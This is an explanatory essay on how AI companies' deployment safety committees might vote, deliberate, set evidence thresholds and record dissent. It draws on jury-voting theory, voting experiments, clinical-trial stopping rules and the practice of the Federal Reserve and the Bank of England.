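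In this example, members vote against their own judgment under unanimity only when their cost ratio is below 114, and in those cases unanimity was already too strict a rule. If Maria's cost ratio were 200, odds of 114 to one would be too low for her to approve, and she would vote to reject. A company that considers a false approval 200 times as bad as a false rejection can therefore use unanimity without this problem, as long as its committee members agree with that ratio.

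Members of an AI company's safety committee may not agree on that point. Each member's vote depends on their own cost ratio, and a product executive may privately put it at 20 while the company's policy implies 200. A unanimity rule gives that executive a respectable reason to set aside a doubt, namely that another member would have caught any real problem. This reasoning doesn't require knowledge of game theory, and most people have probably heard something like it in a meeting.

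### A laboratory test

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way. They put volunteers into groups of three or six and gave each person a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to reach the outcome equivalent to conviction. Some groups also held a straw poll before the binding vote.

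Under unanimity, a large fraction of the volunteers voted to "convict" when their own clue pointed to innocence. This roughly matched the theory's prediction for individuals, which is surprising because few people would work out the pivotal-vote argument on their own.

The group decisions followed the theory less closely. Groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, as intuition suggests but contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. This is probably because people vote inconsistently, and under unanimity one stray vote can block a conviction, so random mistakes protect the innocent. For the groups without a straw poll, Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group decisions with a version of game theory in which people make such mistakes.

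This is only mildly reassuring for a deployment committee. Unanimity may reduce false approvals after all, but partly because members vote unpredictably. A small committee of experienced people who know one another's habits may be less erratic than strangers in a laboratory, and so may vote more as the theory predicts.

### What discussion changes

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors never speak to each other, which is unrealistic. If committee members can talk, Maria doesn't have to guess what the others know. She can tell them why she is worried and ask whether any of them has noticed the same thing.

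Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the model. If the jurors can't reach a unanimous verdict, the judge declares a mistrial and the defendant can be tried again. With these changes, honest voting can again be the best strategy if the jurors want similar things, and unanimity regains much of its traditional appeal.

A failed deployment vote that leads to more testing is much like a mistrial. If Maria's vote to reject would cancel the model, a mistaken rejection is a large loss. If it would only lead to two more weeks of testing, a mistaken rejection delays the model by two weeks, which could raise her cost ratio from 22 to several hundred. She then has good reason to vote according to her doubts. What happens after a failed vote can therefore affect whether members vote honestly.

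In *Deliberative Voting* (2007), the economists Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved that if members can communicate freely before voting, every rule short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. This is because once members have pooled their information and reached a common view, they will all vote the same way, so it makes no difference whether the rule requires three votes or four.

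David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen were less optimistic about unanimity in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006). Under unanimity, a debate can lead all members to reveal everything they know only if it is common knowledge that they would always want the same decision given the same information. Majority rule can sometimes support this full honesty even when members are unsure of one another's preferences. Feddersen had already said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity didn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

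A unanimity rule might lead members to hold back information. Suppose a security chief believes that one colleague will veto any model with a known flaw, however small. Mentioning a minor flaw would then be enough to block the release, so the security chief may leave it out. Under a four-of-five rule, that colleague couldn't block the model alone, so the security chief would have less reason to hide the flaw.

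In experiments, people are more open than this theory suggests. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, much as the theory predicted. Discussion shrank these differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule. Participants generally shared their private information truthfully in messages to the whole group.

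*Why Do Committees Work?* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2023) tested groups whose members had more to gain from being dishonest. Each group had three members, who received private clues that were right 60% of the time, sent one another a message saying "red" or "blue", and then voted. In one version, everyone earned 35 points if the group's decision was correct, but each member also earned 15 points just for voting red. Standard theory predicts that, under majority rule, this bonus would make the messages meaningless and lead everyone to vote red.

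Instead, participants mostly reported their clues truthfully and voted with the majority of messages, giving up the bonus when the messages favoured blue. Misjudging their colleagues doesn't explain this, since they predicted their colleagues' honesty quite accurately, but they greatly overestimated how likely their own vote was to decide the outcome. Breitmoser and Valasek think people behave this way because they overreact to new information, which makes both a truthful message and an honest vote seem more important than they are.

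The bonus roughly models the stake of a committee member who owns shares in the company and would gain from a launch. The laboratory result is encouraging because a known bias didn't corrupt the vote. But the sums were small, the question had a clear answer, and nobody's career depended on it. Members with several million dollars in shares might think harder about how their vote affects their own gain.

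Discussion also takes time. *The Value of Consensus* (Puca, Saral and Sepe, 2022) reports an experiment with groups much like the committee in the worked example, each with five members whose clues were right 70% of the time. The groups had to decide whether a hidden box matched a red box or a blue one. Discussion was free in some sessions, while in others it cost each member 20 or 60 units a minute, out of a prize of 100 for a correct decision.

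The experiment compared a simple majority with two kinds of unanimity. Under "consensus unanimity", all five members had to agree on red or blue, or the group made no decision and earned almost nothing. Under "veto unanimity", the group chose red only if all five members voted for it, and otherwise it chose blue.

When discussion was free, majority and consensus unanimity did about equally well, and veto unanimity did slightly worse. The differences grew when discussion cost money. Groups using majority or veto unanimity discussed the problem less often, while only one of 640 groups using consensus unanimity skipped discussion. Consensus unanimity led to the best decisions, followed by majority and then veto unanimity.

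Most deployment committees with a unanimity rule would have the veto kind, because one member's objection is enough to block a release. That is discouraging, but the voting rule in the experiment also determined who could start and end the discussion, which is unusual and probably explains some of the result. Under consensus unanimity, any one member could start the discussion and all five had to agree to end it, while under veto unanimity all five had to agree to start it and any one could end it. A company could set the discussion rule separately, letting any member demand a discussion and requiring broad agreement to end it, while still needing only four votes out of five to approve a release.

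In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues modelled a committee that can either vote or keep gathering information. They found that a majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members than a rule requiring a larger share of the votes. If three of five members want to stop early, they can end the discussion under a majority rule, but under a four-of-five rule they have to persuade a fourth. In the model, stricter rules led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, a benefit that the original five-member calculation leaves out.

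### When one member's veto helps

A unanimity rule gives every committee member a veto. A company can instead give a veto to one person, as Anthropic may have done with its Responsible Scaling Officer if the officer and the chief executive must both agree. The case for a single veto is strongest when the person holding it knows something the others don't.

Suppose the committee of five decides by majority, but a security specialist who has run separate tests can block the release. The specialist catches nine in ten unsafe models, wrongly blocks one in ten safe ones, and makes mistakes that are independent of the committee's. The company then approves 1.6% of unsafe models and 75% of safe ones. A four-of-five rule without the specialist approves 3.1% of unsafe models and 53% of safe ones, so majority voting with the veto produces fewer errors of both kinds.

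The specialist also has less reason than Maria to ignore a doubt. Suppose the committee has approved a model that the specialist's tests indicate is unsafe. This evidence reduces the odds that the model is safe to about five to one, so the specialist should use the veto if they consider a false approval more than about five times as bad as a false rejection. Maria, who had weaker evidence and voted under a unanimity rule, would have had to consider it more than 114 times as bad to act on her doubt.

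Almost all of this benefit disappears if the specialist works from the same report as everyone else. In the shared-report example, giving a veto to a specialist who always interprets the report correctly would lower the approval rate for unsafe models only from 25.4% to 24.8%. The company would do better to give the specialist a testing budget and access to the model.

Each additional veto also blocks more safe models. If five specialists covering different dangers each independently blocked one safe model in ten, together they would block 41% of safe models. A company might accept that error rate for dangers that could kill thousands of people, but it should give specialists in lesser dangers an ordinary vote instead of a veto.

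How well a veto works also depends on the judgment of the person who holds it. Unanimity protects well against a member who is too eager to launch. If one of the five original members always votes to approve, perhaps because a bonus depends on the launch, the share of unsafe models the committee approves rises from 16.3% to 34.8% under majority rule. Under unanimity it rises from 0.24% to 0.81%, because each of the other four can still stop the release.

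Under a unanimity rule, a single member who always votes to reject, perhaps from fear of being blamed for a disaster, would block every model. With the same member, the committee would still approve 24% of safe models under a four-of-five rule and 65% under majority rule. A company that wants to launch would probably replace that member before long, and the successor would know why and might be reluctant to vote against a launch.

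## How quickly a committee can decide, and how large it should be

In experiments reported in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan (2000) were surprised to find that groups were no slower than individuals, on average, to reach a decision. Blinder had come to believe that committees were slow while he was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve's board, and later wrote that they "tend to be inertial". A company that wants to launch within days may make the same assumption and prefer to let one person decide.

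### An urn and a simulated central bank

The first experiment used 100 people, mostly Princeton undergraduates, in 20 groups of five. Each player faced an electronic urn that started with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed so that 70% of the balls were one colour, and the player had to guess which colour. Players earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw between the change and their guess. They also lost points for guessing before the change. Everyone played both alone and with their group, which decided by majority in half of its rounds and unanimously in the other half.

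The second experiment had the same structure, but players set interest rates for a simulated economy. They had to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% for 20 quarters, while random noise partly hid a lasting change in demand. The delay was the number of quarters between that change and the player's first move.

| | Playing alone | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: average score | 83.7 | 86.8 |
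| Urn: correct guesses | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Urn: average delay, in draws | 6.40 | 6.60 |
| Central bank: average score | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Central bank: first move in the right direction | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Central bank: average delay, in quarters | 2.45 | 2.30 |

Groups did better in both games, and the differences in delay were small enough to be due to chance. The voting rule made little difference. In the urn game, groups that had to be unanimous decided after slightly fewer draws than groups using majority rule (6.34 versus 6.85), and both were right about equally often.

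Blinder and Morgan saw why when they watched the groups. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along immediately, whichever rule applied. This speeds up decisions, but it is worrying for a safety committee because a unanimity rule is meant to let a single doubter hold out, and the doubters in these groups mostly gave in.

### Evidence and hours

"Time" in these experiments meant the amount of data that players saw before acting. Blinder and Morgan didn't time the discussions, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. They thought this didn't matter for monetary policy, where, as they later wrote, "no one cares about how many hours the committee meetings last".

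Meeting time matters to an AI company with 48 hours to decide on a release, but the experiments are still useful because testing usually takes longer than meeting. If a committee of five asks for no more test results than one safety officer would, it needn't lengthen the testing. It adds only the hours its members need to gather, read the reports and talk.

Five committee members can read at the same time, so the reading takes about as long as the slowest member needs. Getting all five on a call at short notice is harder. If each member is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five can join only 59% of the time, but at least four can join 92% of the time. With eight members, the chance of getting everyone falls to 43%. A committee that must act within two days therefore needs a quorum below full attendance, or named substitutes who have read the same reports.

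The speed of individuals may also be a poor target for a committee. Blinder and Morgan thought their students guessed too soon when playing alone, even though being right was worth 60 times as much as saving a draw. The students also shared one goal and lost little money if they were wrong, whereas some members of a company's committee may badly want the launch.

### Why groups did better

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar central bank game at the London School of Economics with 170 students in 34 committees of five. Committees scored 68 on average, against 41 for individuals. Each member entered an interest rate and the computer applied the middle one, so one member's extreme choice could do little harm.

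To measure how much of the improvement this explained, Lombardelli and colleagues compared the average individual score with the score of the middle-ranking player in each committee, which a few terrible performances don't drag down. It explained part of the improvement, but committees also beat the middle-ranking player by a clear margin. The researchers attributed this further gain to learning, since members could see one another's votes after each round.

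Discussion did not measurably improve the committees' scores. Those that could discuss their decisions scored 67, and those that only saw the votes scored 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier trials with Bank of England staff gave a different result, and Lombardelli and colleagues expected discussion to matter more in real policymaking.

Discussion probably matters more than voting in a deployment decision, because a member who only votes to reject doesn't tell the others why, for example that a safeguard fails in Portuguese. But a committee in a hurry could collect provisional votes, each with a sentence of reasons, before it meets. If all the members have the same worry about a safeguard, they can spend the meeting on that.

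### How many members

In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated the central bank game with 252 students at Berkeley, this time with some groups of four and others of eight. Groups again scored higher than individuals (86.6 against 81.1) and waited for about the same amount of data before deciding.

The larger groups scored 2.3 points higher, or 1.3 points once Blinder and Morgan allowed for the members' individual skill. They were no quicker to react and no more often right about the direction of their first move, but they changed interest rates slightly less often, and each change lost points. So small a gain would not justify doubling a committee's size if the extra members made it harder to convene.

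Half of the groups also had an appointed leader, the member who had scored highest when playing alone. Leaders reported the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. Groups with leaders did no better and were no faster than groups without. Blinder and Morgan were cautious about this finding, because a 90-minute session with strangers is too short for a leader to earn respect, and their players never faced a crisis. The finding does suggest that making the best technical expert the chair won't by itself improve a committee's decisions.

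Voting theory also predicts small gains from extra members. If members are each right 70% of the time and err independently, expanding the committee from five to nine raises the accuracy of its majority vote from 84% to 90%. The gain is smaller when members rely on the same test report, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

Central banks' policy committees vary widely in size. *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design* (Vandenbussche, 2006) lists 21 central banks, where the committees ranged from one person to 18 at the end of 2003. Even a governor who decided alone usually had an advisory committee, much as at OpenAI. Vandenbussche describes the basic trade-off: a larger committee can pool more information but is harder to coordinate. The paper adds that members may need an incentive to gather information. In a committee of 15, each member may leave that work to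 the others.

### When discussion time is short

The best size also depends on the voting rule, because members speak one at a time. Maurin and Vidal (2012) modelled this for the European Central Bank in *Monetary Policy Deliberations*. Each member arrives with an opinion that is more likely right than wrong. The committee then talks in rounds, and at most one person changes sides in each round. Each side's chance of winning someone over is proportional to its size. When time runs out, the committee votes.

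If everyone speaks for three minutes per round, a committee of five can complete 12 rounds in a three-hour meeting, while a committee of 20 can complete three. Those rounds are essential under a unanimity rule. In Maurin and Vidal's example, three of four members support the right decision, but without discussion the proposal fails because the fourth opposes it. After a single round, there is a three in four chance that the fourth member switches to supporting it and a one in four chance that one of the three supporters switches to opposing it.

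One study found that a committee deciding unanimously should have fewer than ten members if it meets for up to eight hours. About 20 members would be best only if the committee could meet for 32 to 40 hours. A company that wants unanimous decisions within two days therefore needs a small committee.

Strangely, discussion leads to worse decisions under majority rule in the model. A correct majority gains nothing by recruiting more supporters, but it can lose its majority if a mistaken minority is persuasive. Very large committees do best because they have no time to talk. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a side's persuasiveness depends only on its size. If someone with a recording of a successful attack can persuade more people than someone with a hunch, discussion should help under majority rule too.

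In an experiment, Puca and colleagues varied how much groups of five paid for each minute of discussion. Under majority rule, groups that talked did so for an average of 84 seconds when it was free, 15 seconds at the lower price and about 10 at the higher one. They all still shared their private clues, but the proportion that discussed how to vote fell from 98% to 30%.

Groups that needed all five votes for either answer kept discussing how to vote whatever the price of talking, but they reached no decision in 1% of rounds when talking was free and in 16% at the higher price. So a hurried committee may share its evidence well and still run out of time to agree on what to do. Members could save some time by reporting their evidence in writing beforehand.

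### How much evidence to wait for

A safety committee has to choose between acting now and waiting for another result. A sequential test is a statistical procedure that makes this choice after every result.

Suppose again that the odds are nine to one that a model is safe, and that the company can run a series of independent tests, each right 70% of the time. As with the committee's votes, each pass multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each failure divides them by 7/3. Three passes in a row raise the odds from 9 to 21, then 49, then about 114 to one. Ten passes and seven failures give the same odds, because the result depends only on how many more passes there are than failures.

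A committee could approve a model once it has passed three more tests than it has failed, and hold it back once it has failed three more than it has passed. It would make the right decision 93% of the time, after an average of 6.4 tests. A committee that fixed the number of tests in advance and went with the majority result would need about 12 to be as accurate. The first rule takes fewer tests on average because easy cases end early.

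The right lead depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose that giving up a safe model would cost $10 million and releasing an unsafe one would cost $1 billion. If the odds that the model is safe were 114 to one and the committee had to decide immediately, it should approve, because the odds exceed the cost ratio of 100. But approval would still carry a one in 115 chance of losing $1 billion, an expected loss of $8.7 million, so cheap further tests are worth running. The table gives the rule with the lowest expected cost for each of three prices of delay.

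| Cost of delay per test | Approve when passes lead by | Hold back when failures lead by | Average number of tests | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 7 | 6 | 17 | 0.3% | 99% |
| $500,000 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 1.2% | 82% |
| $1 million | Don't test; hold back at once | – | 0 | 0% | 0% |

As delay becomes more expensive, the committee should settle for less evidence and give up on doubtful models much sooner. At $1 million per test, it should hold the model back without testing, because odds of nine to one are far below the 100 to one it needs to release it. So an executive who argues that there is no time for more testing has not given a reason to release the model.

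These figures assume that each test is independent. Seventeen tests by one team using one method may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. If so, the committee should look for a different kind of test. Some results are also stronger evidence than others. If an expert uses the model to carry out a complete attack, that failed test should outweigh any number of passes on a multiple-choice exam.

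People don't naturally follow rules like these. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, by Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, reports laboratory experiments in which participants gathered too much evidence when they had to choose the amount in advance. When they could gather it step by step, they didn't stick to a constant standard. A company can avoid both problems by fixing the standard in advance and leaving the number of tests open.

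### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Without a fixed standard, a team that wants to launch can keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. In the example, an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the team repeats a failed test up to twice and reports only the pass, the chance rises to 66%. Counting the lead prevents this if the committee sees every result.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. If they check five times, at evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as a result reaches the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug will appear to work about 14% of the time. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who see the results while the trial is running. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor normally decides.

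The trial's designers set the stopping rules before the results come in. One common scheme, devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, requires much stronger evidence to stop a trial early than late. At the first of five looks at the data, the committee recommends stopping only if chance alone would produce so strong a result no more than about once in 200,000 trials. At the last look, the threshold is about one in 24. Over all five looks, a useless drug has only a 5% chance of appearing to work.

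The rules can also require stronger evidence to stop early for benefit than for harm. The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, used such rules when it compared combined hormone therapy with a placebo in more than 16,000 postmenopausal women. In 2002, after an average of about five years of follow-up, breast cancer cases crossed the limit for harm, and the overall balance of risks and benefits was also unfavourable. The researchers stopped the trial about three years early on the monitoring board's recommendation.

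Before testing starts, an AI company could similarly write down which tests count, how large a margin approval requires and which result would stop the launch on its own. That takes time, but the company can do it while the model is still in training. The committee then has less to argue about in the final 48 hours, and a member who wants to lower the standard has to say so openly.

Developers often change a model after it fails a test, whereas a drug stays the same during a trial. The model's earlier passes then come from a different version. If the change is a small filter, most of those passes may still be informative, but after substantial retraining the committee should restart its count.

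## Dissent, the chair and the published record: lessons from central banks

A company can set its standard of evidence before testing starts and still decide badly if committee members don't voice their doubts in the meeting. Central banks are a good place to study this problem because the Federal Reserve keeps transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, so researchers can compare what members argued with how they voted.

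### Two meetings, step by step

At full strength, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members, who all attend and speak, though only 12 vote. Before each meeting, staff send them economic forecasts, a survey of regional conditions and a paper setting out several options for interest rates. Meade (2002), in *Central Bank Decisions*, describes the two rounds of discussion that followed under Alan Greenspan, the chair from 1987 to 2006.

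In the first round, members gave their views on the economy in no fixed order while Greenspan mostly listened. In the second, a staff member presented the policy options without recommending one, and then Greenspan proposed a rate before the other members spoke. The others responded, he made a final proposal, and the members voted one at a time, starting with him. The Fed now names any dissenters when it announces a decision, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases the transcript after about five years.

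The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) did several of these things the other way round. In Meade's account, a deputy governor opened with a review of the economy and a proposed rate. The other members followed, and the governor spoke last before putting a final proposal to a simultaneous vote. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes a later two-day routine in which members debated freely on the first day and read out prepared statements on the second. The Bank now publishes the votes and minutes with the decision.

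Speaking last keeps the governor's opinion from influencing the others, but it also lets the governor join whichever side is winning.

The two committees also expect different things of their members. Blinder has called the FOMC "autocratically collegial", meaning that the chair more or less dictates a consensus. By tradition, members dissent only if they find it unacceptable. MPC members answer individually for their votes. Meade repeats an anecdote that a Fed chair who failed to win a majority would have to resign, whereas a Bank of England governor can lose a vote and stay in office.

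### How often members dissent

From 1970 to 2002, members of the Federal Reserve's FOMC other than the chair voted against the decision 7.8% of the time. The rate was 16.6% for members of the Bank of England's MPC, which first met in 1997. The gap is wider over similar years, because the FOMC's rate was only 3.6% from 1994 onwards.

FOMC members disagreed more than their votes suggest. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to compare members' stated views with their votes. Voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time but cast dissenting votes only 7.5% of the time, so more than a third of the disagreements disappeared before the vote. (These are Meade's corrected figures. The original article gave much higher ones.)

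Members without a vote that year spoke against the proposal 19.3% of the time. Having no vote to explain may have made them franker. But all of them were presidents of regional banks, while the voters included the Fed's governors, who work in the same buildings as the chair.

*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023) uses the transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990 to record the interest rate each member wanted. A member whose preferred rate was a full percentage point away from the rest of the committee's was only about six percentage points more likely to dissent. The chair mattered more, with members almost 12 percentage points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin.

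Dissenters also seemed to lose influence. Each dissent in the previous four meetings reduced the effect of a member's preferences on the committee's decision by almost 20%. Howes and colleagues interpret this mainly as punishment, though they acknowledge that members may dissent when they already expect to keep losing the argument.

If Fed governors are punished for dissenting even though their full terms last 14 years, AI companies should be worried. OpenAI's safety advisers serve one-year terms, so they are far less secure.

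Some reasons for staying quiet are respectable. Meade suggests that members may worry about weakening the Fed, or want to support a chair who has to defend the decision to Congress. They may also hope to win the argument at a later meeting. Laurence Meyer, a governor at the time, said he listened closely to discussions because "it could change my mind, even if it could not change my vote" that day.

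Waiting for the next meeting makes some sense for interest rates, because the committee reconsiders them about six weeks later, but not for an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights.

### How much power the chair has

In all 40 meetings from 1992 to 1996 that Meade studied, the committee adopted the interest rate Greenspan first proposed. He may have dictated the decisions, or he may have been good at proposing rates the others would accept.

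Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, tried to distinguish between such explanations by comparing four models of how a committee decides. Suppose the interest rate is 4% and five members would prefer 3.75%, 4%, 4.25%, 4.5% and 4.75%, with the chair preferring 4.75%.

| Model | How the committee decides | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | A change needs more than a bare majority, here four votes. Two members oppose any rise, so nothing changes. | 4% |
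| Simple majority | The middle member's preference wins. | 4.25% |
| Chair controls the agenda | The chair proposes the highest rate that the middle member likes no less than 4%. | 4.5% |
| Chair as dictator | The chair's preference wins. | 4.75% |

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia tested the models against the decisions of five central banks, including the Fed and the Bank of England. The consensus model fitted best at all five, even though the banks had different formal rules.

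A company's written voting rule may be a poor guide to how its committee behaves. A committee with a majority rule may in practice wait until nearly everyone agrees. Waiting is the cautious choice for a new model, which stays unreleased in the meantime, but if staff are already using the model, waiting leaves it on.

*Voting in Central Banks* (Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal, 2016) adds a chair who knows each member's preferred rate and proposes only what a supermajority will accept, which means four votes in a committee of five. If the current rate is below the second-lowest preferred rate, the chair proposes raising it to that level. If it is above the second-highest, the chair proposes cutting it to that level. Otherwise, the chair proposes no change. With the preferences in the table and a current rate of 3.5%, the chair would propose 4%.

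This chair never loses a vote, though a few members still dissent. When Horváth and colleagues also let members express reservations about a decision, the model closely reproduced the voting patterns at both central banks. In the model, the votes also help predict the next change in interest rates. Meade cites evidence of this at the Bank of England, where a minority's votes gave a clue to where rates were heading, so a dissent can be useful even when it doesn't change the decision.

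A chair who never loses a vote may still have to compromise. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, modelled a committee whose middle member can sometimes make a counter-proposal. If counter-proposals never happen, the chair can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. The more likely they are, the closer the chair's first proposal has to be to what the middle member wants. For every Fed chair from 1974 to 2008, a version of the model with some chance of a counter-proposal fitted the data better than one in which the chair dictates the outcome. Ruge-Murcia (2022) found much the same at the Bank of Canada.

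But the transcripts seem to show that the chair mostly gets his way. Howes and colleagues estimate that when the chair wanted to move rates by one percentage point, the committee moved them by more than 0.8 points. Governors had about half as much influence, and regional presidents had less. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue, though, that what a chair says in a meeting already allows for what the others will accept. This could explain why he gets nearly everything he asks for there. Meyer recalled that Greenspan visited the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

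A dominant chair may also affect the evidence a committee receives. *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance* (Claussen, Matsen and colleagues, 2011) presents a theoretical model in which central bank staff produce better advice in a flat organisation than in a hierarchical one.

### The dissents of 2025 and 2026

Dissent at the Fed became more common in 2025, while President Trump was publicly demanding lower interest rates and attacking the chair, Jerome Powell. In July, two governors Trump had appointed, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, voted for a cut when the committee held rates steady. No two governors had dissented together since 1993.

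In September, Stephen Miran joined the board while on leave from his job as a senior White House economist, and cast the only vote for a cut twice as large as the one the committee approved. In December the vote was nine to three, with Miran wanting a larger cut and two regional presidents wanting none. Miran and Waller dissented again in January 2026.

Waller was a candidate for Powell's job, so it was easy to see his July vote as an attempt to please the president. Whatever his motives, he had given reasons that others could check. He had argued that the job market was weaker than it looked, and two days after the meeting the government lowered its estimate of job growth in May and June by 258,000. The committee cut rates in September.

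A departing chair may also have less power to discourage dissent. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues made this point in *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), as Powell's term approached its end in May 2026. In January 2026, MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* forecast a lasting move away from the very low dissent rates of the previous 30 years. MUFG expected the size of the change to depend on Powell's successor and on how political the Fed became. Trump chose Kevin Warsh, who had reviewed the Bank of England's transparency in 2014. In an interview with Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Ellen Meade said she expected him to seek more open debate at Fed meetings.

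The Bank of England's committee was even more divided. It voted five to four to hold rates in November 2025 and five to four to cut them in December, after the governor, Andrew Bailey, changed his vote. It still decided on schedule both times. Recording dissents is useful to a company with a launch date because it lets members object without delaying the decision.

### What happened when the transcripts became public

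For years, Fed staff kept typed transcripts of FOMC meetings, while most members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. The transcripts' existence became public in October 1993 under pressure from Congress, and the Fed soon agreed to publish the old ones after a five-year delay. It later extended the policy to new transcripts. Greenspan had warned that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

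The change created a natural experiment, because members had not chosen it and most had not expected it. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares what members said before and after 1993, and finds that they became less willing to voice dissent once they knew the public would eventually read their words. An earlier version (2004) reports this effect for opinions on both current interest rates and the likely direction of future ones.

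A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The economy changed over those years, and Greenspan's authority may have grown. Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more, while changes in the economy affect both groups.

The study covered the 19 members who were serving in late 1993, over the four years before and after the change. Software counted the words, questions and numbers in members' remarks and sorted the remarks by topic. The second column of figures in the table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than a colleague's with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

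| Measure | Average change, all members | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned, economic round | +53% | +48% |
| Words spoken, policy round | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements, policy round | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy round | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned, policy round | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not voicing dissent | No clear change | +3.5% |

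Newcomers seem to have prepared more. In the economic round, which members could prepare for, newcomers used more data and raised a wider range of topics. But in the policy round, where they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and raised a narrower range of topics.

The evidence that newcomers voiced less dissent is weaker. The 3.5% change amounts to about three percentage points, which would be roughly a fifth of their voiced dissent. But the software inferred dissent from the topics members discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of who disagreed, the result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

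To weigh better preparation against greater conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics a newcomer had raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans, depending on how topics were compared. The researchers concluded that the benefit of preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

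That conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't show that interest-rate policy got better, and a topic can spread without improving a decision. The loss of questions is a particular concern for a safety committee, because a question may uncover a problem that no prepared statement mentions.

### What a company could copy

The transcript studies suggest treating preparation and discussion differently. Collecting written votes and reasons before the meeting would encourage members to prepare, as well as saving a hurried committee time. Maier recommends something similar for central banks, partly to stop members from relying on other people's preparation. He cites a study in which relay swimmers swam faster when their individual times were made public. Once a lone doubter has put the doubt in writing, they may also be less quick to give in than Blinder and Morgan's students were.

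The chair should also write down a view before talking privately with any members, and should speak last in the meeting. The members could then vote simultaneously, as the Bank of England's do. Speaking last may matter more at OpenAI, because the chair there has the final say over the group's advice. Someone else, perhaps the head of testing, could open the meeting by presenting the evidence without proposing a decision.

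The committee should also let members make counter-proposals. If the chair proposes a full release, two members could ask for a vote on releasing the model without access to a web browser. Otherwise, members who object to only one feature must either block the launch or accept all of it.

After the vote, the company could send every dissent to the board under the member's name. Half a page would be enough to explain what the member thinks will go wrong, how likely it is and which test could settle the question. The board should also receive the other members' written views, because the Fed's record shows that a unanimous vote can reveal little about what members think. For example, a member might approve a launch but put the risk of serious harm at 10%, which is important for the board to know.

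To make dissent safer, the board could also take over reappointments from the chief executive.

Delayed publication is harder for AI companies to copy. The Bank of England publishes transcripts of the prepared statements from the second day of its policy meetings after eight years, but keeps the first day's debate private. Hansen and colleagues consider this a sensible way to encourage preparation without discouraging debate. An AI company could publish votes and written reasons after a delay, removing details that would help an attacker, and make no transcript of the discussion.

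Eight years would be too long for an AI company, since the model would be obsolete and many committee members would have left. A year or two might work better. The company also can't promise complete secrecy, because a court may order it to hand over its records.

### Posturing and leaks

One objection is that members will write for their future readers. A member might dissent from every launch to build a reputation for caution, or to say "I warned them" after a disaster. Hansen and colleagues review some theories which predict that publicity makes people who are confident in their ability more contrarian. Members may also speak for a constituency. Bobrov, Kamdar and Ulate (2024) found that a regional president was about nine percentage points more likely to dissent in favour of lower rates when unemployment in their district was one percentage point above the national level. A company's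 head of security or head of sales could similarly speak for their own department.

A record at least makes such habits visible. If one member has opposed 11 of the last 12 launches, the board can take that into account. It can also check whether members' specific predictions came true, such as a warning that users would get past a safeguard within a week. Checking predictions works poorly for rare catastrophes, since a member who correctly put the risk at 2% will usually look wrong. That is a good reason to ask members for specific predictions about safeguards as well as an overall vote.

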